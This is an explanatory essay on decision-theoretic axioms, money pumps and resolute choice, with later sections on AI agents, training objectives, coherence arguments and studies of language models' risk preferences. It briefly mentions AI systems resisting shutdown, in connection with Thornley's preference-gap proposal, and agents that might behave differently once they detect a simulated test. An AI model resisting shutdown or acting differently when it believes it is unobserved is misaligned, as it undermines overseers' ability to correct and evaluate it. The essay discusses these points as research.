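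Another worry is that avoiding losses might gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. This matters to Petersen because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using such gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Petersen argues that if the agent knows the decision tree, or has probabilities for its possible forms, the set of plans it finds acceptable at the start doesn't shrink. For example, a mule that can't rank hay and water may walk towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but either choice was acceptable to it when it set off. If options appear that the agent had never considered, it may fill some gaps, but Petersen proves a limit on how many.

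### Dropping ordering or dropping independence

A theorist can weaken expected utility theory by giving up either independence or *ordering*, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (Seidenfeld 1988) compares the two options. According to the *Editors' Note* published with the replies, Seidenfeld argues that agents who give up independence are incoherent in sequences of choices, while agents who follow Isaac Levi's theory, which gives up ordering, are not. In the same issue, McClennen defends giving up independence, and Hammond opposes giving up either.

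As Rabinowicz explains in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, the argument assumes that replacing an option at a choice node with one the agent likes equally should not change which plans are acceptable. The risk-weighted agent violates this assumption. At the node in the staged tree, it values the gamble on $3M at 0.917, the same as a sure sum slightly under $1M. From the start, however, a plan to take the gamble is worth 0.55 and a plan to take the sure sum is worth 0.458, so the replacement moves the plan from above to below the 0.50 that the agent assigns to taking the $1M.

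An agent with gaps in its preferences can pass the test. In Levi's theory, such an agent has a set of probability and utility functions, and an option is acceptable only if it maximises expected utility under at least one probability-utility pair. If two options have the same expected utility under every pair, replacing one with the other doesn't change the value of any plan. If the agent has no ranking between two options, they don't count as equally good, so the test doesn't apply to them.

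Critics complained that the assumption about replacement begs the question against anyone who rejects independence. Rabinowicz notes that Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the assumption, which the two went on to dispute. Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) finds the argument more persuasive than its critics allow, and identifies the central issue as how an agent should predict its later choices between options it likes equally. The risk-weighted agent faces this problem if the $3M has a utility of 3, because its two options at the node then tie.

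Both versions of the argument concern agents that choose act by act. A resolute agent can reply that it ranks whole plans, and that it never replaces one option at a node with another because doing so changes the plan's lottery. So Seidenfeld's comparison doesn't rule out McClennen's position.

Gaps in preference cause less trouble in a decision tree than violations of independence do. In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011), Huntley and Troffaes consider any choice rule, including rules that leave gaps. They prove that choosing whole plans agrees with choosing node by node exactly when the solution to a tree also solves each smaller tree within it. Backward induction can work even when this condition fails.

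The condition fails in the two painting trades. Among whole plans, A and B are acceptable and A⁻ is not, but at the second trade alone, both A⁻ and B are acceptable. If the agent carries both options back to the first trade and compares them with A, it still gets the right answer, because it discards A⁻ there. In the staged tree, the risk-weighted agent discards the gamble at the node, so backward induction eliminates the agent's best plan.

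### Continuity

An agent can violate continuity by valuing one outcome so highly that it prefers any chance of that outcome to a sure alternative. Suppose it prefers any chance of eternal life, with nothing otherwise, to $20. It also prefers $20 to $10, so it would give up $10 for any chance of eternal life, even one in a trillion. A trader can then collect the $10 and make the chance that he must provide anything in return as small as he likes. Gustafsson calls this the Lexi-Optimist Pump.

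This is not quite a money pump, because the agent gets something for its $10. Gustafsson therefore needs a stronger premise than unexploitability, one that also forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a change. He admits that this premise may be less plausible, but still finds it compelling.

Strict money pumps can't exploit every violation of continuity. Gustafsson mentions an agent that always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of the worst outcome, looks at the next-worst outcome only to break ties, and so on. Its preferences satisfy the other three axioms, and no scheme can force it into a sure loss. Agents like this one, or like a person who won't accept any chance of death for a second candy bar, instead face a Lexi-Pessimist Pump, in which they pay a fixed fee to remove a risk, however small.

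Someone who thinks eternal life is infinitely better than money can reply that $10 is a fair price for any chance of it. Gustafsson answers that this person should also pay any finite sum for any increase in that chance, however small, which seems fanatical. He acknowledges that infinite differences in value, if they are rational, might justify this. The argument is therefore strongest against agents whose preferences include no such differences.

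For continuity, evaluating policies instead of acts makes almost no difference. Each money pump has only one choice, to pay or not, so the agent has no later choice to predict and no plan to abandon. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents with these preferences all pay. In longer trees, an agent that violates only continuity still satisfies independence, so its best plan matches its later choices unless someone predicts them. Planning further ahead doesn't make the agent more moderate, since every extra payment still raises the chance of the outcome it values most.

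## Whether a violation disappears when outcomes are described more fully

Whether an agent violates an axiom depends on which outcomes we count as different. The running example describes outcomes only as sums of money, so an agent that also cares about something else may look inconsistent until the descriptions include it. The economist Peter Diamond published the best-known case of this kind in 1967, and Machina later retold it as a story about a mother and her two children.

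### The mother's coin

A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail (A) and giving it to Benjamin (B), but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either outright. She assigns heads to Abigail, the coin lands heads, and she gives Abigail the treat.

If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat" (A) and "Benjamin gets the treat" (B), these preferences violate independence, because an agent that satisfies it never prefers a mixture to both of its parts. The mother prefers a fair coin to B, so independence requires her to keep that preference when each option is mixed with an equal chance of A. The first mixture gives Abigail a 3/4 chance and the second is a fair coin, so she must prefer a coin weighted three to one in Abigail's favour to a fair one. By the same argument with the children swapped, she must also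 prefer a coin weighted towards Benjamin to a fair one. A mother who wants to be fair prefers neither weighted coin to the fair one. She might rank lotteries by the product of the children's chances, as Garrabrant's couple does with expected utilities, which gives 1/4 for a fair coin, 3/16 for a weighted one and 0 for an outright gift.

*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the example and finds that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with independence. Several economic models of concern for others leave out this kind of fairness when they are extended to lotteries using expected utility theory.

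After the toss, the mother can give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss again. If she ignores the toss that has just taken place, she faces the same choice as before, so she tosses again. This repeats after every toss, and she never hands over the treat. To act on the result, she has to reject separability or describe her options differently.

Suppose we describe each outcome by who gets the treat and whether they get it fairly. Let a fair result have a utility of 1 and an unfair one a utility of 0:

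| What the mother does | Outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to either child without a toss | That child gets it unfairly | 0 |
| Tosses the coin and keeps to the result | Abigail or Benjamin gets it fairly | 1 |
| Tosses heads, then gives it to Benjamin | Benjamin gets it unfairly | 0 |

She now maximises expected utility, so the violation is gone. She also satisfies separability, because after heads she chooses between "Abigail, fairly" and "Benjamin, unfairly", a choice she didn't have before the toss.

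### Machina's reading and the reply

Machina uses the simpler description and concludes that a rational agent may care about branches that did not occur. After heads, the mother prefers giving the treat to Abigail only because the coin could have landed tails. Gustafsson replies, as the philosopher James Joyce did before him, that the outcomes differ. The mother must care about fairness, or she would have no reason to toss a coin. If this concern is rational, getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes, and after heads she is choosing the better outcome still available.

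Both sides agree on what the mother does and that it is reasonable. The tails branch also matters under the second description, because Abigail's treat is fair only if Benjamin had a chance to win it. This description includes that branch in the outcome instead of in the rule for choosing. That seems natural in the mother's case, since Benjamin has a complaint if he never had a chance, but not if he lost a fair toss.

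The point is harder to extend to an agent that wants only money and takes B in the staged tree. Benjamin had a claim to his chance of the treat, but nobody had a claim to the 1/3 chance of getting nothing that the agent faced earlier. So someone can accept the mother's behaviour and still think the agent should ignore the risk once it has passed.

### When two outcomes count as different

If we could redescribe outcomes without limit, no behaviour would violate an axiom. For example, the coffee drinker has cyclic preferences between one, two and three lumps of sugar. We could count one lump when the alternative is two as a different outcome from one lump when the alternative is three. If we did the same for two and three lumps, her three preferences would involve six outcomes and form no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if redescription were unlimited, expected utility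 theory would be empty as a standard of rationality, because nobody could fail to meet it.

The philosopher John Broome responds by restricting redescription. He allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. The mother's outcomes pass this test if it is rational to care about fairness, and the coffee drinker's fail it if it is irrational to care which other cups were on offer.

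Gustafsson revises Broome's rule because it would treat two outcomes as the same if they were so unlike each other that rationality forbade any ranking of them. Gustafsson instead treats two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them.

Either rule avoids the charge of emptiness. But we can't tell whether an agent satisfies independence until we have decided what it may rationally care about, and the axioms don't settle that. For example, Gustafsson accepts fairness as part of an outcome but rejects the fine-grained reading of resolute choice, in which the outcome includes having kept to a plan. Someone who thinks keeping to a plan is worth caring about will count it as part of the outcome.

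The Encyclopedia entry describes two alternatives. The first is to choose the description that gives the simplest good fit to all of an agent's attitudes, not just the choice in dispute. The second is to accept that redescription is always possible and use the theory only to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. Under the second alternative, it is no objection that the theory is empty, but the theory can no longer support a claim that violating independence is irrational.

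Some theorists explain the Allais choices without changing the outcomes. In Buchak's theory, winning nothing is equally bad in every lottery, but how much it lowers a lottery's value depends on the other prizes. *On The Independence Axiom* similarly argues that the 89 per cent chance of $1M matters in the first choice because it helps make the million certain. Bradley and Stefánsson extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to include statements about what would have happened, so the value of winning nothing can depend on what the agent would have won if it had chosen differently.

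### Regret in the running example

Redescription can also account for the running example. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with the usual numbers, except that getting nothing after turning down a sure $1M has a utility of −1 instead of 0. B is now worth ½ × 2.75 − ½ × 1 = 0.875, so the agent prefers A, which is worth 1. The up-front choice doesn't include a sure $1M, so B′ is still worth 0.917 and A′ 0.667, and the agent prefers B′. Any regret penalty above 0.75 gives the same two preferences.

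This agent makes the same choices as the risk-weighted agent in both problems, but not in the staged tree. If it reaches the node and takes B, it turns down a sure $1M. The plan to take B is therefore worth 2/3 × 0.875 = 0.583, and the plan to take A is worth 0.667. The agent plans to take A and does so, whereas the risk-weighted agent ranks "take B" higher at the start.

The regretful agent still pays the trader in the Independence Money Pump. Paying 0.01 prevents the trader from offering A, so if B then wins nothing, the agent hasn't turned down a sure million. Paying is worth 0.907, while refusing leads to A and is worth 0.667. But the agent isn't certain to be worse off than if it had refused both offers. If it reaches the last node and B wins nothing, it has lost 0.01 by paying, but it would have lost 1 by refusing both offers. It has bought protection from regret that it couldn't have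 had for free, so a critic has to argue that the regret itself is irrational.

### Outcomes that fit only some decision trees

Gustafsson points out that if an outcome includes information about the rest of the decision tree, it can occur only in trees that match that information. For example, "Abigail wins the treat in a fair toss" can't occur in a tree without a fair toss, and "nothing, after turning down a sure $1M" can't occur in a tree where nobody offers a sure $1M.

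The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent can rank every mixture of any two lotteries. Once we include regret in the outcomes, B′ is no longer a 2/3 chance of B, because getting nothing brings regret under B but not under B′. The original pair of choices therefore no longer tests independence. To get a real 2/3 chance of B, the agent must have a 2/3 chance of reaching a point where it turns down a sure million. That happens in the staged tree, where the regretful agent ranks the plans as independence requires.

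If every outcome described its whole tree, no outcome could occur in two different trees. Independence would then never let us infer what an agent should do in one tree from what it does in another. We could still ask the agent to rank impossible lotteries, and some theories require such rankings. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, for example, requires preferences over acts such as one that gives a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. But no one can offer the agent such an act, so the agent's choices can't reveal how it ranks the act.

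Redescription weakens money pump arguments in the same way. Gustafsson accepts that once outcomes include everything an agent cares about, the decision trees his arguments use may no longer be possible, so he needs his separate argument against caring about plans.

### Utilities that depend on what would have happened

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, build the alternatives to a decision into the outcome from the start. Each option d has a *potential outcome* Y(d), which is what would happen if the decision-maker chose d. Only the potential outcome of the chosen option becomes the *realised outcome*. With two options, 0 and 1, a *standard utility* has the form

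u(d; y_d),

and depends only on the decision and its realised outcome. A *counterfactual utility* has the form

ũ(d; y₀, y₁),

and depends on both potential outcomes. It lets a doctor count a death that a new drug causes as worse than a death that the drug would have prevented.

The four axioms then apply to lotteries over complete descriptions. Each description gives the decision, all the potential outcomes and any relevant facts about the person affected. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over these lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility, which is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. The proof applies the original theorem to a larger set of outcomes. If a further axiom says that the results of unchosen options don't matter, the counterfactual utility reduces to a standard one.

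The main example comes from experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. These choices therefore violate independence if the outcomes are just sums of money.

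To reproduce them, Koch and colleagues use a regret formula that David Bell proposed in 1982. If the chosen option pays y and the other would have paid z, the utility is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

The last two terms add a small bonus for having done better than the alternative and subtract a much larger penalty for having done worse. If a separate draw determines the result of each option and λ is 0.003, the four expected utilities are roughly:

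| Choice | Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,000 for sure | 2,985 |
| First | 80% chance of $4,000 | 1,580 |
| Second | 25% chance of $3,000 | −23,664 |
| Second | 20% chance of $4,000 | −820 |

In the second choice, someone who takes the chance of $3,000 has a 15 per cent chance of winning nothing when the other ticket would have paid $4,000. Under the formula, this is as bad as losing about $163,000. The example shows that a counterfactual utility can produce these choices, but this utility is not a believable measure of how much regret people feel.

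These preferences satisfy independence over complete descriptions. Each description records which option the person took, so the two options in the second choice aren't mixtures with a common third lottery.

The theorem also applies to preferences that look cyclic. Suppose lottery *a* pays 2, 4 or 9, *b* pays 1, 6 or 8, and *c* pays 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. Someone who wants only to do better than the alternative prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, because the preferred lottery in each pair pays more 5/9 of the time. Koch and colleagues find no cycle over complete descriptions, since *a* against *b* and *a* against *c* are different lotteries. The same kind of redescription removed the coffee drinker's cycle, so the charge of emptiness applies here too.

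Koch and colleagues think decision-makers should choose their own utilities and decide which outcomes to distinguish, while statisticians work out which decisions follow. They don't propose a restriction like Broome's, but one of their examples suggests that the content of those choices matters. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had described a counterfactual utility that ranks a 1/6 chance of death in Russian roulette above a 1/7 chance, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or set cash bail. If the two potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest in 1/7 of cases and causes one in 5/42. Bail reduces arrests overall, but a judge who gives half as much weight to preventing an arrest as to causing one will release the defendant, which many people would find reasonable.

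Critics also object that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person. The expected value of a counterfactual utility usually depends on how often each pair of potential outcomes occurs, which can't be determined from ordinary data.

### Inferring an agent's preferences from its choices

If an agent takes A over B and B′ over A′, we can't tell from these choices whether its ranking of lotteries over money violates independence or it maximises expected utility over outcomes that include regret. The staged tree can distinguish a resolute agent with the risk-weighted preferences, which plans to take B and takes it, from the regretful agent, which plans to take A.

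Bell's formula gives the same result as the simpler regret penalty. Suppose someone has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and otherwise gets nothing, whatever they planned. The plan to take the $3,000 is worth about 746, and the plan to gamble is worth about 395. They therefore plan at the start to take the $3,000, as they would on reaching the choice, even though they prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 when the two are separate tickets.

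An observer could still explain the resolute agent's choice of B by adding "having kept to the plan" to the outcome. To test whether a policy-level agent violates independence, the observer therefore has to decide what counts as part of an outcome before seeing the choices. If only money counts, an agent that takes A in the outright choice but follows a plan to take B in the staged tree violates the axiom. If keeping to a plan also counts, the same behaviour may be consistent with it. The observer can then test that explanation by checking whether the agent also keeps to plans when its preferences between lotteries give it no other reason to.

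## Whether AI agents that can commit should be expected to violate independence

An agent that violates independence can escape the money pump if it will keep B when the trader offers A. People find this kind of resolve difficult, but AI agents may find it much easier, which would remove one reason to expect them to satisfy independence. The ability to commit doesn't determine how they will rank policies, though. That depends mostly on how developers train them and what people ask them to do.

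### What lets an AI agent commit

A neural network becomes a fixed policy when developers stop training it and freeze its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. It then gives each act the same probability whenever the input is the same, and it has no later self that could revise the policy. This doesn't make the network resolute, because it may still work out its best act from its current position, just as a chess program's fixed code evaluates each position afresh. The network may therefore take A at the node every time.

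Other parties can also inspect an AI agent. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem could read the agent's code instead of judging its character. Weights are harder to read than ordinary code, but anyone who has them can run the agent through a simulated rescue and see whether it pays the driver. This test works only if the agent can't tell the simulation from a real rescue.

Finally, developers can run many copies of an agent. Copies with the same weights and input choose with the same probabilities, so an agent that considers abandoning its plan should expect its copies to abandon theirs too. In effect, it is choosing a policy for all of them.

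Copies can also make a cautious agent bolder, much as planning for many choices at once does. Suppose a thousand copies of the risk-weighted agent each choose between A and B and care about their total utility. If each gamble has its own draw, wins and losses tend to even out, so the best policy for the group is to take B. If a single draw decides all the gambles, they can't even out, and the copies take A.

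### What training selects

In reinforcement learning, developers let a network act in an environment, score the results with numbers called rewards, and adjust the weights so that acts that led to more reward become more likely. A history is everything the agent observes and does in one run. If P(h | π) is the probability of history h under policy π, and R(h) is the total reward in that history, the standard objective is the sum, over every possible h, of

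P(h | π) × R(h).

Ranking policies by expected total reward is a policy-level evaluation, because it compares whole policies from the start of the run. Expected total reward is linear in the probabilities of histories (as expected utility is, with R in place of u), so the ranking satisfies independence over histories.

In the staged tree, for example, suppose the rewards equal the usual utilities, 1 for $1M and 2.75 for $3M. Runs that end at the first chance event earn nothing under either plan, so they favour neither act. The plans' rewards differ only in runs that reach the node, where B earns 1.375 on average and A earns 1. Training therefore leads the network to take B, as it would if every run began at the node.

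A network that preferred A in the outright choice would earn less there, and training would change it. But training corrects only the choices that come up. If every run uses the staged tree, a resolute network with risk-weighted preferences takes B and earns the same as an expected utility maximiser. How it would act in an outright choice then depends on how it generalises. So the standard objective never pushes a network to violate independence, but it pushes against a violation only where that violation lowers earnings on the training tasks.

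### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for this to be true.

They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, and rank each policy only by the lottery it produces. This is plan reduction applied to trained agents. It rules out, for example, a preference between two policies that differ only in a situation neither ever reaches.

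The preferences must then satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, *Temporal γ-Indifference*. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an act, and let t·A be the lottery A with that step added to the front of every history. For each step there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two mixtures:

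- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, adding t at the front multiplies the gap between A and B by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the reward r(t) depends only on the step itself. With just the first four axioms, we can still define a reward for each step, but it may depend on everything that happened before. Independence is necessary in both cases.

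An agent's best act can depend on its past even if the agent doesn't violate independence. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its objective is the average total minus λ times the variance. If it always takes 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it takes whichever reward it didn't get the first time, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when λ is above 2, and it requires the agent to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom, because an agent that counts the first reward as part of its current situation can learn the same policy from ordinary expected reward. However, the objective does violate independence as a ranking of all lotteries, since variance isn't linear in probability.

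Constrained objectives cause a more serious conflict. They ask for as much of one reward as possible while keeping the expected amount of something else within a limit. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its expected energy use per shift must not exceed 1 unit. A fast trip earns 2 and uses 2 units, a slow trip earns 1 and uses 1 unit, and there is an even chance that nobody wants a ride. The best policy is to drive fast if there is a passenger, which uses 1 unit on average and earns 1, while driving slowly earns only 0.5. But once a passenger appears, a fast trip is certain to use 2 units, which is over the limit, so a taxi that re-evaluates at that point will drive slowly.

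The taxi violates independence because the chance of an idle shift reverses its ranking of the two trips. It also violates continuity. A slow trip uses the whole allowance, so adding any chance of a fast trip puts the mixture over the allowance and makes it worse than staying parked.

It also violates what Bowling and colleagues call *Sequential Consistency*, a weaker condition that follows from independence. If one continuation of a history is better than another once the history is certain, it must also be better when the history is only one possibility among several. They think this condition is much harder to reject than independence, and point out that constrained objectives violate even this. But the condition is close to separability, and the risk-weighted agent violates it in the staged tree. The taxi's owner may also have good reason to reject it. If she wants to limit average energy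 use over many shifts, she earns the most by having the taxi keep to its policy and drive fast whenever it has a passenger.

### Training on the worst half

Developers who worry about accidents might run each policy many times and rank policies by the average result of the worst half of their runs, which financial analysts call expected shortfall. This is the risk-weighted rule with a different risk function, which is 0 for any chance p up to a half and 2p − 1 above that.

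The running example doesn't reveal the violation. B and B′ both pay nothing at least half the time, so they score 0, and the agent goes for the $1M in both choices. Consider instead a safe option that pays 1 for certain and a risky one that has a 4/5 chance of paying 2 and otherwise pays nothing. The worst half of the risky option's runs consists of the 1/5 that pay nothing and another 3/10 that pay 2. Their average is

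(0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.5 = 1.2,

which beats the safe option's 1.

Now suppose that a quarter of all runs contain an impossible task instead, which pays nothing whatever the agent does. The risky policy pays nothing in 2/5 of all runs, so its worst half consists of those runs and another 1/10 of all runs that pay 2. The safe policy's worst half is split evenly between runs that pay nothing and runs that pay 1.

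| Policy | Every run offers the choice | A quarter of runs are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Take the risky option | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Take the safe option | 1 | 0.5 |

The impossible runs are the same under both policies, yet they reverse the ranking, which violates independence. Training on the mixed runs selects the safe policy. If the agent then applies the same measure when it reaches the choice, it ignores the impossible runs and prefers the risky option, by 1.2 to 1. Acting on this preference lowers its score, measured from the start, to 0.4. If it foresaw the switch, it would accept a loss of up to 0.1 to have someone remove the risky option.

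Re-evaluating at the node makes the agent more cautious than its plan in the running example, but less cautious here. Developers who chose the objective for safety would therefore want the agent to keep to its policy.

The example also shows that what the agent learns depends on which training runs the developers use. It learns to take the risky option if they start every run at the choice, but the safe one if they mix in impossible tasks, even though those tasks are unrelated to the choice. McClennen's instructions don't specify when the start is, and here the developers decide that, perhaps without noticing.

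### Resolute policies and discounting

A trained agent may need to keep to a plan even if it satisfies independence. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines naive, sophisticated and resolute policies for agents that give less weight to later rewards. Exponential discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better, gives it a weight of 1/(1 + kt).

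In their example, k is 1, and an agent can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). It can also go home for a reward of 0, either at once or after buying the membership.

| Course of action | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefits | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
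| Go home at once | 0 | |

The resolute policy is to buy the membership and exercise. A naive agent buys it but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate prove that the three kinds of policy coincide under exponential discounting, the only kind of discounting that never leads to such reversals. They also prove that a resolute policy exists in any problem that must end within a fixed number of steps. That policy may have to keep track of time, though, because the right action in a situation can depend on when the agent reaches it.

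The resolute policy maximises an expected discounted total calculated from the start. That total is linear in probability, so the initial ranking satisfies independence. The ranking violates Temporal γ-Indifference, because adding the purchase at the front reverses the preference between exercising and going home. An observer therefore can't infer that an AI agent violates independence just because it sticks to a plan it would no longer choose.

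### Coherence arguments as forecasts

Writers on AI safety have often predicted that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility. Their *coherence arguments* start from the premise that such agents won't pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. The writers then cite theorems that supposedly prove that only expected utility maximisers are sure to avoid such strategies.

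Thornley replies that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a way of representing preferences and isn't about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are about dominated strategies, but they rest on disputable premises. And Gustafsson uses them to establish what rationality requires, not to predict what advanced AI agents will be like.

Thornley's counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences that never picks an option worse than one it has turned down. The resolute agent is a similar counterexample for independence, since pressure to avoid sure losses gives it no reason to change.

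An agent that can't yet commit and keeps paying traders could stop doing so either by committing to a policy or by becoming an expected utility maximiser. Either change would lead it to take B in the staged tree, as it wants from the start. But an expected utility maximiser would also take B in the outright choice, where the original agent prefers A, so by its own ranking the agent does better to commit. This suggests that an agent able to modify itself would keep violating independence and stop re-evaluating.

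The *complete class theorem* comes closest to what coherence arguments need. Roughly, it states that if preferences are complete and transitive, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. These probabilities needn't be the agent's own. For example, the safe policy in the worst-half case is undominated because it does better whenever the gamble fails. It maximises expected reward for anyone who thinks the gamble succeeds less than half the time, but the agent knows that the chance is 4/5. An observer could still describe the agent as a pessimistic expected utility maximiser, but that description would fail if the impossible tasks were removed, because the agent would then switch to the risky option.

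### Selection for resources

Another forecast is that expected utility maximisers might eventually prevail through competition, whatever developers intend, because agents that gain more money or computing power may spread at the expense of others. But which agents competition favours depends on how we measure success.

The earlier bet offers an even chance of gaining 50 per cent of one's wealth or losing 40 per cent. If agents pool their winnings and the largest expected total wins, competition favours those that accept the bet. If each agent has to live on its own wealth, and success depends on how a typical agent fares after many rounds, competition favours those that refuse. Both kinds of agent can still maximise expected utility.

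Competition favours a violation only if success isn't an average of some function of the results. Suppose developers keep whichever design has the higher median reward. The risky option has a median of 2 and the safe one a median of 1, so they keep the design that gambles. If the task is impossible in 40 per cent of runs, the gamble pays off in only 48 per cent of all runs and its median falls to 0. The safe option still pays in 60 per cent of runs and has a median of 1, so the ranking reverses. If designs instead compete in pairs and the higher earner survives, selection may not even favour a transitive ranking, since three lotteries can form a cycle in which each beats the next more than half the time.

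A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* suggested that relative wealth could explain the Allais choices. Ending up with nothing means losing nearly every competition if almost everyone around you has a million, but it leaves you no worse off than most of your rivals if nine people in ten have nothing. Human instincts may have evolved for situations where everyone faces similar gambles. AI agents that compete with each other could develop the same preferences, but these would violate independence only if outcomes describe just the agent's own wealth.

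### Agents that act for people

An AI agent may also violate independence because the people it serves want it to. If several people share an assistant, it may try to balance their prospects, as Garrabrant's couple do, so its ranking of policies won't be linear in probability. A company might tell an agent to maximise profit while keeping the expected harm to each customer below a limit, which is a constrained objective like the taxi's.

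Serving one person can have the same effect. Many people make the Allais choices, and an agent that manages such a person's money could reasonably adopt their attitude to risk. It would then need to know which of the client's preferences to follow, since a client with the preferences in the running example would tell it to take B at the start and A at the node. An agent that always obeys the latest instruction chooses act by act, even if it could have committed itself.

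These reasons are more specific than the forecasts based on coherence or competition, because they start from what developers and users may want. Without such a reason, the best guess is that an agent trained on expected reward will satisfy independence over histories, whether or not it can commit. An agent that can commit loses less by violating independence, so we should expect more violations among agents that have both this ability and an objective that isn't linear in probability.

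### How language models choose between gambles

Language models learn first from human writing, where they could pick up human departures from expected utility. They then usually learn from rewards, which could teach them to calculate averages.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched between the two. With a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, the switching point for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6, which corresponds to perfect risk neutrality on this test. The older models were also closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts together. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models give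 steadier answers because they calculate expected values.

Some models chose differently when the tokens went to someone else:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Larger sums also made several models more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10 per cent of a gamble's expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 24 per cent when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing at the lower value and about 8 per cent at the higher.

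These results concern acts, and they can't show whether a model violates independence. An agent with the risk function from the running example, and utility proportional to tokens, would switch at 6.67. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the number of tokens raised to the power 0.63 would switch at the same point. These gambles all had even odds, and an experimenter would have to vary the probabilities as well as the payoffs to distinguish the two agents.

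Mikaelson and colleagues also used realistic stories. In some, a result below a threshold triggered a disaster, such as a bridge closure or the seizure of a bank. Some models seemed to treat the threshold as one they must never cross, and their answers hardly changed when the wording did. A model that refused even the smallest risk of crossing it would violate continuity, but we can't tell from 50-50 gambles whether a model is that strict.

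Other studies compare whole theories of choice. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models took the gamble in 94.3 to 99.9 per cent of trials where it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10 per cent of trials where it had the lower. Yet prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe human choice, was the best-fitting theory for eight of the nine. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) also found that prospect theory often predicts how models choose, and that much of the variation depends on the language of the scenario.

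Prospect theory allows violations of independence, but a good fit to an agent's choices doesn't prove that the agent violated it. The theory fit the choices in the 2026 study partly because most models took the sure option when its expected value equalled the gamble's. An expected utility maximiser with diminishing marginal utility for money would do the same.

### Tests of the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms. For independence, they asked each model to compare two lotteries, then mixed both with a third and asked again. A model's score was the fraction of cases in which its preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't.

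The independence test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the prompts tell the model to maximise its monetary gain, and a model that follows instructions will calculate average payoffs. In the printed example, the model chooses between a 67 per cent chance of $30 and a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is better on any rule that respects stochastic dominance, so the risk-weighted agent would also choose it and pass. The test can catch confused answers, but this item can't detect a considered violation of independence.

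Tak and colleagues also found that most models nearly always preferred a bet on an urn with a known mix of colours to one on an urn with an unknown mix. This preference alone is consistent with expected utility, because a model may believe that the unknown urn contains fewer winning balls. To rule this out, the experimenter would also have to offer the bet on the other colour.

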